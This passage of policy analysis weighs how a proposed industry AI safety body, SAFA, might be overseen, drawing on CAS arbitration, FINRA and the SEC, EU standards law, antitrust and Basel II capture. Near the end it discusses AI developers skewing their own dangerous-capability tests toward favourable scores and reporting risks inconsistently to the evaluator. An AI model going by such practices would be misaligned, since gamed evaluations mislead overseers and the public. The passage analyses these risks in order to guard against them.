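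The Swiss court has so far read the ruling narrowly. In December 2025 it heard the case of a Norwegian footballer who had left a Russian club because of the war in Ukraine. He and his new club jointly owed the Russian club more than three million euros in compensation. Sportlegis' *SFT 4A_226/2025* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat ordinary contract disputes between clubs and players as forced arbitration. The footballer had also raised the point too late. This decision leaves room for stricter review of doping bans, since those come from a sports body, not from a contract the player negotiated.

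### Seraing and the national courts

The EU's Court of Justice has gone further than Strasbourg in one respect by allowing courts outside Switzerland to re-examine CAS awards. The case involved a Belgian club, RFC Seraing, that had sold a Maltese company a share in the economic rights of some of its players. FIFA, football's world governing body, prohibits such deals, so it fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several periods. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the penalties, and Belgian courts then refused to reconsider them because they regarded the award as final.

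In *Football* (2025), decided in August, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow national courts to treat the award that way. Under the ruling, a national court must be able to examine in depth whether a CAS award is consistent with EU public policy, meaning the most fundamental rules of EU law. It must also be able to grant temporary relief and, in cases about competition or free movement, order an end to the illegal conduct. If national law or a sports body's rules prevent this, the national court must disregard them.

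The judges reasoned mainly that FIFA had imposed arbitration on the club and that the Swiss court, being outside the EU, could not ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the ruling could disrupt the system for reviewing awards. Courts in different countries might well reach different conclusions about the same award. That would be a disadvantage for a sport that needs common rules, but a single final court is a good solution only if it can correct serious mistakes.

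### A tribunal that AI developers could not refuse

Public courts tend to scrutinize arbitration more closely when people cannot refuse it, so their scrutiny of SAFA's tribunal would probably depend on how much a developer needed SAFA's approval. If a hospital bought only approved models, a developer that disliked the tribunal could find other customers, much as Eiffage could find other building work. If the United States closed its market to models that failed the tests, as Hassabis eventually wants, a small American developer would be closer to Pechstein's position. Its signature on an arbitration agreement would be weak evidence that it thought the tribunal was fair.

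The European rulings would not bind American courts, which usually enforce arbitration agreements between companies and review awards on narrow grounds. A SAFA tribunal in California might therefore face less scrutiny than CAS. The reasoning in Seraing could still help a developer if an award kept its model out of the EU and raised a question of competition law, although the case was limited to sport. Semenya would probably help less, because the Strasbourg court expects less rigorous review when a dispute is only about money, as Weible and colleagues explain, and a developer's losses would be mostly financial.

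Some anti-doping procedures could work for AI. SAFA could keep an exact copy of a model that failed and let a different laboratory repeat the test, like the analysis of a B sample. It could also appeal when an auditor was too lenient with a developer. But SAFA's founders might not want it to appeal against leniency towards themselves, so a public agency such as CAISI would need the same right. The choice of arbitrators would also be a problem, because three companies could control SAFA's list, whereas dozens of sports organisations share influence over the list at CAS.

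None of this would help the hospital with the old computers, which has no contract with SAFA or the developer and so no standing before the tribunal. It would be in a similar position to a swimmer who finishes fourth behind someone she suspects of doping, except that WADA may appeal on the swimmer's side. Because the hospital never agreed to arbitration, it could still sue the developer in an ordinary court after an attack. It would have to prove that the model had made the attack possible, and the best evidence might be in test records that only SAFA and the developer had seen.

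## Governments and courts behind a private standard-setter

A court hearing the hospital's case could order SAFA and the developer to hand over those test records. Public authorities can also cancel a private standard-setter's penalties, take board seats away from its founders, and make other changes it is unlikely to make itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has powers like these over FINRA, the brokerage regulator on which the three companies modelled SAFA.

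### What the SEC can do to FINRA

FINRA is a private corporation, but nearly every US firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. In a 2024 court opinion, Judge Millett traces self-regulatory organisations like FINRA back centuries, to groups of traders who adopted their own rules to keep the public's trust.

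US securities law requires FINRA to file its rule changes, including changes to its bylaws, with the SEC. The SEC publishes each proposal and invites comments. It normally has 45 days to approve the change, reject it or open a longer inquiry, and the whole process can take 240 days. Some changes, such as many fee changes, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

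A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC examines the evidence afresh and may reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it.

The longer timetable would be too slow for Hassabis's plan to revise AI tests every three months. After 240 days, a third version of a test would be due while the agency was still deciding on the first. SAFA could instead apply new tests at once and let the agency suspend them, but the agency would then need staff who could spot a bad test within weeks.

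The SEC can also try to replace a private arrangement. 29 exchanges and associations run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US markets. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking it over and funding it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The industry would lose control of the system, and Congress could then cut the database's budget.

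### The Nasdaq dealers and the 1996 order

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated dealers and owned Nasdaq, the stock market where many of them traded. Dealers called market makers offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. They earned the difference, known as the spread.

At the time, Nasdaq prices usually moved in eighths of a dollar. If every dealer avoided the odd eighths, the narrowest possible spread would be 25 cents instead of 12.5. Someone who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay an extra $125. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers hardly ever quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks.

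The SEC (1996) investigated and found that NASD had known about this convention since at least 1990. NASD also knew that some market makers retaliated against others who offered better prices, but it did not investigate properly. It let dealers refuse to trade at their own quoted prices and report trades late, although its rules usually required reports within 90 seconds. Yet it judged firms that wanted to join by criteria that were not in its rules. The SEC blamed these failures partly on the market makers' undue influence.

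NASD settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC censured it and imposed 14 requirements. People from outside the industry had to hold at least half the seats on NASD's board and several important committees. NASD's staff gained sole discretion over which cases to investigate and prosecute, and an independent consultant had to report on progress for three years. The SEC did not seek a fine, because NASD had committed to spend $100 million on better supervision.

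The order was only partly responsible for the non-industry majority. In July 1996, a month earlier, the SEC had approved a plan that gave outsiders most of the seats on a board of nine to thirteen, though only two of them had to represent the public. But NASD was under investigation at the time and could probably guess what the SEC would demand. The order then made the change harder to reverse, since NASD would need the SEC's permission to go back below half.

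This is a fairly good example of a public authority making a powerful industry accept a result it had resisted. It is a weaker example of supervision, because the SEC had been responsible for overseeing NASD all along. The SEC issued its order six years after the earliest warnings it identified, and two outside economists did much to expose the problem.

### FINRA asks for an industry majority

FINRA now wants to reverse part of that reform. Its board has 22 to 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). The industry holds ten seats, the chief executive holds one and the public holds the other 11 to 14.

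On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board with one or two more industry members than public members, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest possible board, of 13, would have seven industry members, five public members and the chief executive. The largest, of 20, would have ten industry members, nine public members and the chief executive. The 1996 order requires at least half the members to be public, so FINRA has separately asked the SEC to lift that requirement.

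FINRA argues that circumstances have changed because NASD parted with Nasdaq in 2006, so the regulator no longer owns the market whose dealers it supervises. It points out that its professional staff control enforcement, that members take no part in judging cases, and that the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA expects a smaller board with a larger share of industry members to be more efficient and make better use of their expertise.

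The sale of Nasdaq removed one conflict, but the SEC also found that market makers had too much influence over the body meant to discipline them. FINRA still disciplines the firms whose representatives would hold a board majority. The cited safeguards are useful, but several came from the same 1996 order, and the board would still control the organisation's budget and policy.

Control of the committees may matter more than a margin of one or two seats on the board. FINRA explains that its board appoints public governors from candidates proposed by the nominating committee. Bureaucracy Times reports that, under the proposal, industry members could hold the majority on that committee too. They could then choose which members of the public sat on the board, and would have little reason to choose their most persistent critics.

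The independent majority that Hassabis proposed for SAFA's board could disappear in the same way once public attention had moved on. FINRA has to publish its proposal, explain it and persuade the SEC, but SAFA's founders might be able to make the same change at a private meeting unless someone outside SAFA had to approve its bylaws.

### How much power a private body may hold

American constitutional law also limits how much government power Congress or an agency may give to a private body. The main rule, the private non-delegation doctrine, allows private bodies to help the government only under a public agency's authority and supervision. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces the doctrine to two disputes about coal.

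In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules competed with the people who had to follow them. Four years later it accepted an amended version in which boards of producers only proposed prices and other rules, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

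The court applied the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies for a fund that makes service affordable, using figures that a private company calculates. The challengers complained that the FCC simply approved whatever the company sent. The court replied that the figures needed the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that this was enough. An agency with the power to reject SAFA's tests could therefore approve every one without reading it and still satisfy this part of the doctrine.

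Courts have been stricter about punishments. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped it from carrying out an expulsion before the SEC had reviewed it. A brokerage that has to close during its appeal may go out of business before it wins. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not bar a firm from the trade on its own.

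The ruling was a narrow, preliminary decision about expulsion, and two of the three judges refused to stop FINRA's proceedings altogether. The third, Judge Walker, thought that FINRA was exercising government power as soon as it investigated and prosecuted a firm. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, FINRA would probably have to involve the SEC much earlier.

Cases about horse racing may settle that question. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, propose national rules on doping and track safety and help enforce them under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In June 2026 one federal appeals court held that the corporation's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The corporation can investigate, fine and sue without asking the FTC first, and the judges thought a review at the end came too late. Another appeals court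 disagreed, partly because the FTC could make rules requiring the corporation to ask permission first.

Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to decide, and their petitions were still pending in September, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government supports the law, and its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the corporation as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. The government chose those words carefully, since a body that only proposes and assists is easier to defend than one that decides.

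Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, has applied this history to AI. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that there is a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority. The government has limited expertise, follows slow or arbitrary procedures, and is poorly equipped to fund the science of testing on the necessary scale. Other countries might also trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government. But he warns that self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and that its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

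These barriers would hardly affect SAFA as currently planned, because a voluntary body exercises no government power. They would matter if the United States closed its market to models that failed the tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then be making binding rules for their competitors, much as the large coal producers did, and a federal agency would need the power to reject those rules. After *Alpine*, it would also be legally risky to let SAFA keep a model off the market before the agency had reviewed the test result. Releasing the model during the review could be dangerous, so the government would need either a very quick review or its own power to delay a release.

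### Europe's harmonised standards

The European Union has given private standards a public role for decades. The European Commission asks one of three recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, for a standard that supports an EU law. Experts, many of whom work for companies, write it. The Commission checks the standard against its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows such a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though a manufacturer may prove compliance another way.

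In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret one of these harmonised standards because the standard was part of EU law. The case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard for such rock. In ruling that it could, the Court of Justice stressed that the Commission had initiated and supervised the drafting of the standard, and that the standard took legal effect only through publication in the Official Journal.

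Under *James Elliott*, a national court can ask the Court of Justice what an unclear standard requires, so the organisation that wrote the standard does not have the final say on its meaning. It is less certain how far the Court would go in annulling a standard's technical content, and an ordinary person can still find it hard to bring such a case. The Commission also began to check standards more thoroughly, and industry groups complained that this delayed publication.

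In a second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, including one on children's chemistry sets. The Commission refused because the standards organisations sell these documents and claim copyright in them. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to find out what the law requires.

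Under the reasoning in *Public.Resource.Org*, if a SAFA standard gained legal effect in Europe, somebody could ask for the whole document, including any secret AI tests in it. SAFA might be able to keep the individual questions out of the standard, but readers would learn little from a pass mark without knowing how hard the questions were. For SAFA's work to become a harmonised standard, one of the three European organisations would have to adopt it and the Commission would have to accept it.

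Europe's AI standards also show how slow this route can be. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by April 2025. The first important draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. The next month the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, largely because the standards were not ready.

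For frontier models, which those standards do not mainly address, the EU's AI Act relies on a code of practice that independent experts wrote in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission published the code in July 2025 and then confirmed that developers could use it to show they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A harmonised standard could eventually replace the code and would give developers a stronger legal presumption that they comply.

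Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act still requires them to meet the duties behind it. The Act lets the Commission demand information from a developer and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A developer that dislikes the code therefore has to find another way to comply, whereas it could ignore SAFA's standard.

### When competitors write the rules

Antitrust law lets rivals challenge a rigged standard even if no agency supervises the standard-setter. The best-known American case concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the boiler code, and the vice-chair of the relevant subcommittee was an executive from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for these devices.

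A smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling a competing device with a time delay. McDonnell & Miller discussed a question about such delays with the subcommittee's chair, then arranged to send it to the society. The chair drafted an unfavourable answer, which the society sent out on its own letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

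In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although its leaders had not approved the scheme and the society had gained nothing from it. The volunteers had used the society's authority, and the society was in a good position to stop them. A winning claimant in such a case can recover three times its losses, so a standards body has a strong financial reason to watch its committees.

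In *Allied Tube*, companies manipulated a standard-setter's vote at a public meeting. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on letting builders run electrical wires through plastic pipes. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The association let the vote stand because the steel companies had not broken its rules. A plastic pipe maker sued Allied Tube, the largest of the steel companies. Allied argued that its actions were lobbying, since many state and local governments turned the association's code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1988.

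These cases would give SAFA a reason to keep a founder's employee from judging a competitor's model and to stop companies from filling a meeting with their own supporters. But antitrust law protects competition, so it works best against a standard that unfairly keeps someone out. If SAFA's tests were so easy that every developer passed, no competitor would have lost a sale. The hospital with the old computers could object to the danger but would probably have no antitrust claim.

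AI companies worry that the same antitrust law could prevent them from cooperating on safety. In 2023 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. A shared method for finding dangerous abilities is fairly easy to defend, because each company can still decide when to release its models. An agreement to delay those releases is legally much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defense that they had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

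The companies have a point, because uncertainty about the law could discourage even harmless cooperation. But a general exemption would be a poor solution, since the public would have to trust the companies to use it only for safety. A 2004 American statute already gives standards bodies partial protection by sparing them triple damages if they notify the government of their work and use open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

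North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The board claimed immunity from antitrust law as a state agency. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected that claim because no state official independent of the market actively supervised the decision. Congress could apply the same principle to AI by granting antitrust protection for a delay in releasing models only if a public official had examined the evidence and approved the delay.

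### The WTO's six principles

International trade law adds some pressure. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base many of their product rules on relevant international standards, much as the SPS Agreement does for food. In 2000 the committee overseeing the technical barriers agreement adopted six principles for writing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries' needs.

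Openness has already affected a WTO dispute. Mexico complained that the United States had not used an international agreement's standard for labelling tuna as safe for dolphins. In 2012 the WTO's appeal body held that the standard was not an international one for this purpose, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. It relied partly on the principles from 2000.

SAFA would probably fail the same test because three American companies founded it and chose whom to admit. That could help a country that wanted tougher rules, since SAFA's founders could not easily persuade their government to present SAFA's standard as the international norm. SAFA might still fail to attract the countries it excluded, and the principles would not directly require it to admit them. The technical barriers agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to an AI model offered over the internet.

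### A backstop with its own politics

SAFA could face lawsuits even with no public authority behind it. If its founders set it up as an American charity, a state attorney general might also be able to act, as California's did over the proposed sale of the .org registry. But most judges and attorneys general wait for a problem to reach them. Nobody would routinely read SAFA's draft tests or inspect its records, and nobody would have the power to order new members onto its board. In 1990 NASD had rules against much of what its dealers were doing, but it changed how it was run only when an agency with power over it forced it to.

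A public authority can have the wrong priorities too. The SEC had no Democratic commissioners when FINRA asked for its industry majority. Ten days later, President Trump nominated two people to the SEC's empty seats and two to the agency that oversees futures markets. They included the first Democrats he had chosen for either regulator in his second term (Almazora, 2026, *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC's empty commission seats*). In 2025, Trump had ordered agencies such as the SEC to submit important draft rules to the White House. If the SEC supervised SAFA, a president could press it to pass a favoured company's model or to fail a critic's.

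The June freeze on Anthropic's models and the White House's secret vetting framework are real grounds for this worry. A government backstop that acts this way could make developers more obedient without making their models safer. FINRA's system is better in this respect because the SEC has to publish proposals and courts can review its decisions, though courts usually defer to regulators on technical questions.

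If the United States made SAFA's tests compulsory, the US Constitution would require a federal agency to have the final say. That supervision would also weaken one argument that Frazier reports for a private evaluator, which is that other countries might trust it more. The government of Kenya or Brazil, for example, would have to decide whether to rely on tests that an American president's appointees could change.

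## How regulated firms shape their own standards

Like presidents, the companies that have to pass SAFA's tests might want to change them. These companies know more about frontier AI than most governments do, and they will still be there after the next election. Mattli and Woods argue in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009) that powerful firms can take over a regulator most easily at the global level.

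Mattli and Woods think that open meetings and fair procedures are not enough to prevent this. As Lall (2012) summarises their argument in *From failure to failure*, the people who would lose from a bad rule must also know how it would harm them, find allies with money and technical skill, and agree on what they want instead. The hospital with the old computers might not be able to do any of these things.

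### Telling capture from expertise

SAFA would need the companies' advice. If a Google engineer points out a fault in a hacking test and SAFA drops the test, Google benefits, but the engineer may have been right. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) therefore sets a high standard of proof for claims of capture. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, that the industry intended this, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused much of the change.

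It is often hard to say what the public interest required. Writing for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the laws Congress has passed. A private standard-setter may have no such law behind it, but it usually publishes its aims, which critics can compare with the final standard.

A 1927 decision about American radio shows why claims of regulatory capture need careful proof. The federal regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers, although economists later cited it as a classic case of capture by existing stations that wanted less competition. They also describe Nolan McCarty's argument that honest regulators of a complex industry may appear to favour it because they depend on it for information. The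 result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" if the public would be better off without the regulation, and "weak" if the regulation still does some good but less than it could. They think weak capture is much more common. Abolishing the rule is a poor remedy for weak capture because it would leave the public worse off.

Moss and Carpenter also describe cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe they are serving the public. An AI tester who has spent ten years among people who think slower release is the greater danger may pass a model of doubtful safety without any inducement.

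### Who pays

Money is the most obvious way to influence a standard-setter. The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded AI tester with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid those agencies to rate their bonds, and a company that disliked its rating could try another agency. SAFA's founders could not easily switch to another body, but they could threaten to leave.

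| Body | Main source of money | What the payers can do |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Fees from registries and registrars, mostly for each domain name | They owe the fees under their contracts, but large registrars can block changes to part of them |
| WADA | Half from the Olympic movement and half from governments | A government can withhold its share |
| Codex | FAO and WHO. Host countries pay for many committee meetings | Governments can press for cuts to the two agencies' budgets |
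| Basel Committee | The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own | Commercial banks have no payment to withhold |
| FINRA | Compulsory fees from the firms it regulates | A firm cannot stop paying and stay in business |

ICANN's income rises with the number of domain names. For most generic domain endings, the registry pays ICANN about 26 cents a year for each name and the registrar pays about 20 cents. Verisign pays the most because it runs .com, but it cannot withhold its fees when the Board decides against it. Registrars have more control over their fees, because ICANN can collect the variable part only if registrars that together pay two-thirds of all registrar fees approve it. This gives the largest registrars a say over the budget of the body that accredits them.

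The sports movement and governments fund WADA in equal shares, so neither can finance it alone. A large contributor can still disrupt WADA by withholding its dues, as the United States did for 2024.

A compulsory levy gives companies less opportunity for this, but they may gain influence when it is renewed. American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. The law behind these fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates targets with the industry, including how quickly it should complete reviews. SAFA's founders would have even more influence if they decided each year how much to give.

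Funding explains only part of regulated firms' influence on standards. The Basel Committee takes no money from commercial banks, yet researchers have documented in detail the banks' influence on its rules.

### Staff, information, early drafts and expensive rules

People who move between a regulator and the industry it oversees bring useful knowledge, but they may also bring loyalties or hope for a better-paid job later. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that suited the industry, then left for a senior post at a company she had regulated. They think capture is plausible in such a case but point out that the job move doesn't prove it.

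Firms can also influence standards by controlling information. Regulators often cannot tell what a rule will cost without asking the companies, and the companies choose what to measure. One proposed remedy is a "Sentinel", an independent body of experts that could demand information from regulators and publish its own assessment but could not make rules. *Making Good Financial Regulation* (Pagliari 2012) reports the objections that a Sentinel would be hard to fund without taking money from existing regulators, and that what counts as the public interest is a political question experts cannot settle alone.

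Companies that see a draft early can change it before others know it exists. Lall thinks this early access matters more than wealth. Once officials have worked on one approach for months and companies have begun to invest in it, a better alternative becomes harder to adopt. Pagliari discusses requiring regulators to publish details of their meetings with industry and explain how they used the advice. Small companies and consumer groups could then see what was happening, but they would still need someone with the time to read what regulators published.

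Large companies can also benefit from a demanding rule if their rivals cannot afford to follow it. For example, if SAFA required a test that cost five million dollars, Google could easily pay for it, but a start-up might give up on its model. The cost to rivals would not prove capture, because SAFA might have good reasons for choosing the test. Assessing capture would require finding out whether a cheaper test could have found the same dangers.

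### Capital and risk weights

All these channels except direct funding appear in the history of Basel II, the bank rules that the Basel Committee wrote between 1998 and 2004. The dispute was over how much capital banks should hold, which determines how large a loss they can absorb before they fail.

Suppose a bank had $100 million of loans to companies and $100 million of bonds issued by a rich country's government. The committee's 1988 accord gave the loans a risk weight of 100% and the bonds a weight of 0%. The bank had to hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted total, so it needed $8 million for the loans and nothing for the bonds.

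The weights were crude. Lall notes that a loan to a large, secure company required as much capital as an ordinary customer's overdraft, although the overdraft was riskier and earned more interest. A bank could therefore increase its profits by taking more risk without holding more capital.

If the bank instead uses its own model, which gives the company loans a risk weight of 60%, it needs only $4.8 million of capital for them. The original $8 million would then be enough for about $167 million of similar loans. The old rule required more capital than necessary if the model is right, but if the model understates the risk, the bank could lend two-thirds more with the same protection against losses. Capital usually costs a bank more than borrowed money, so its managers have a strong reason to prefer the lower requirement.

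### How large banks won the right to use their own models

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby group for large international banks, began asking for the use of banks' internal ratings in November 1997. The Basel Committee announced its review of the old accord at a conference the following September, where Bank of England economists presented a study that found "significant hurdles" to using these ratings. The committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, contained only a few paragraphs on the idea.

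The IIF had better access to the Basel Committee than most of its rivals. Peter Cooke, a former chair of the committee, helped found the IIF. In 1995 a later chair set up confidential discussions with the IIF's head, Charles Dallara, after the two met at a social event. William McDonough, who chaired the committee during most of the work on Basel II, was a close friend of Dallara's. Before the negotiations began, the IIF had already set up its own committee to advise the regulators on the new rules.

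In February 2000 the IIF published a report arguing that banks' models were reliable. According to Lall, every member of the Basel Committee had come to agree by mid-2000, and a working group was developing the rules informally with the IIF. The second draft of the rules, in 2001, described the models approach in detail.

Many smaller banks learned of the plan only from that draft. They complained that they could not afford the models and that their largest competitors would be allowed to hold less capital. An official from an association of small American banks told Lall that the approach was by then "already set in stone". The central banks of China and India raised similar concerns. When five large developing countries protested at a private meeting in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to derail the process. The committee made only minor changes to this part of the accord before adopting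 it in 2004.

Derivatives dealers won another concession in 2001, when the committee dropped a proposed extra capital charge for certain risks in credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The dealers' association had argued that losses on them had been minimal. A former committee member later told Lall that the industry had persuaded the committee to go too far, and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks."

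### Lall against Young

Lall concludes that large banks captured the process. In 1999 the committee promised that the new rules would at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system. A later American study found that minimum capital requirements would fall by 15.5% on average at banks using the most advanced models. A 2006 study of more countries found that requirements would fall by up to 26.7% at such banks and rise by 1.7% at banks using the standard method.

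Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and reached a more cautious conclusion. Lobbyists with access did not always gain influence, and when they did, the rules sometimes became stricter. His earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), found that conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a lobbying campaign succeeded.

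Goldbach (2015) found that international banks got 17 of their 43 proposals into Basel II, or about 40%, while the committee succeeded with 28 of its own 45, or about 62%. These figures give Young only limited support, because the count gives a technical detail the same weight as permission to use internal models, which was worth far more to the banks. The banks could lose most of their requests and still get the one they cared about.

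Another study, *The political economy of financial regulation*, used leaked records of regulators' votes on Basel II and Basel III and found that a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. The effect came from regulators who had worked in large banks. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even where those banks together had a larger share of the domestic market. Shared good reasons for opposing a rule would not explain why a regulator's previous employer mattered so much.

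The best argument against Lall is that the committee may have thought it was keeping its promise. Institutional Investor's *Basel Under Threat* describes an earlier test on 365 banks in 43 countries, which found that average requirements would stay close to existing levels. The committee later multiplied the capital figures from banks' credit models by 1.06 to offset part of the expected fall in requirements. These facts count against the idea that the regulators knowingly gave the banks what they wanted. But Carpenter and Moss define capture by the industry's intent, so regulators who made an honest mistake could still be captured.

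Lall seems right about internal models, the most valuable part of the accord. The rule moved away from the aim the committee had published, and the IIF had worked for years to bring that rule about. Young is right that this does not describe every part of Basel II. Some regulators also had their own reasons to want more accurate risk weights, so the banks probably did not cause the whole change. Since banks still had to hold capital, this looks like weak capture, although lax bank rules badly harmed the public in 2008.

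### What German banks' models left out

Most countries on the committee adopted Basel II quickly. Germany introduced internal models in 2007, and its banks moved their loans to the new system in groups, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, one bank might have a loan to a company under the new system while another still had a loan to the same company under the old one. Both banks estimated how likely the company was to default within a year, but only the first bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

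*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' estimates, made in the same year, of the chance that the same company would default. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. If banks had used the default rates that followed, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the loans whose requirements depended on their estimates.

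An unexpected recession could make every bank's risk estimates look too low, but it cannot easily explain why two banks gave different estimates for the same company. The interest rates are even harder to explain as bad luck, because banks charged at least as much on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk. The underestimates were also larger at banks that were short of capital, and where the rules gave banks more freedom over the calculation.

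Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system, so the gap doesn't mean that somebody at each bank changed the numbers. The gap was wider for loans that banks made after the reform. They suggest that the new incentives made the models less accurate, as often happens to a measure when people have a reason to do well on it. Supervisors had approved every model, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of settings.

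Large banks that adopted internal models also increased their lending by about 9% compared with those that did not, so the small banks' complaints in 2001 were well founded.

In 2013 the Basel Committee published a study of how much banks' risk weights differed. It found that up to three-quarters of the variation came from real differences in what the banks owned. To examine the rest, it asked 32 large banks to assess the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank reporting a capital ratio of 10%, the choice of method alone could raise or lower the figure by up to two percentage points, though the effect was smaller for most banks. An investor therefore could not be sure that a bank reporting 11% was safer than one reporting 9%.

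It took more than ten years and a financial crisis for the committee to limit banks' use of internal models. In 2016 it proposed curbs, and the IIF replied with an 83-page letter warning that they would reduce lending, according to Treasury & Risk's *Debate over Basel Capital Requirements* (2016). The final rules of 2017 kept internal models for many loans but limited how far they could reduce a bank's total capital requirement.

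### Developers that test their own models

According to GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, the idea behind Basel II was to let banks develop their own methods while supervisors made spot checks. SAFA could easily end up with a similar arrangement. Developers have the computers, staff and earliest access to each model, so it would be cheaper for them to run the tests and let SAFA inspect the results.

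The German evidence suggests that such results could be too favourable even if nobody lied. A developer has to decide how long its testers search for a dangerous ability, which instructions they try and when a strange result counts as a fault in the test. If a high score would delay a product worth billions, many of these small decisions could favour a low one. SAFA's inspectors might find each decision reasonable, as German supervisors apparently did when they approved the banks' models.

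An AI developer's risk estimates would be harder to check. Thousands of companies borrow from German banks, and some default every year, so researchers could compare the default forecasts with what happened. If a developer estimates that its model has a one in a thousand chance of helping somebody cause a disaster, researchers could learn little from years without one about whether the estimate was right. A bank also loses its own money when a borrower defaults, whereas much of the harm from an AI-assisted attack would fall on people who had no dealings with the developer.

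AI is easier in another respect, because an outside laboratory can run the same test on the same model the next day, whereas the outcome of a loan can be observed only once. SAFA could also look for evidence of what a developer believes when it is not trying to pass, similar to the banks' interest rates. A developer that reports a low risk of cyberattacks to SAFA but warns its insurer or its own engineers about them should have to explain the difference.

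### The American Petroleum Institute before and after Deepwater Horizon

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is a trade association that lobbies for the American oil and gas industry and writes its technical standards. It has published nearly 700 standards and recommended practices since 1924, and regulators in many countries use them.

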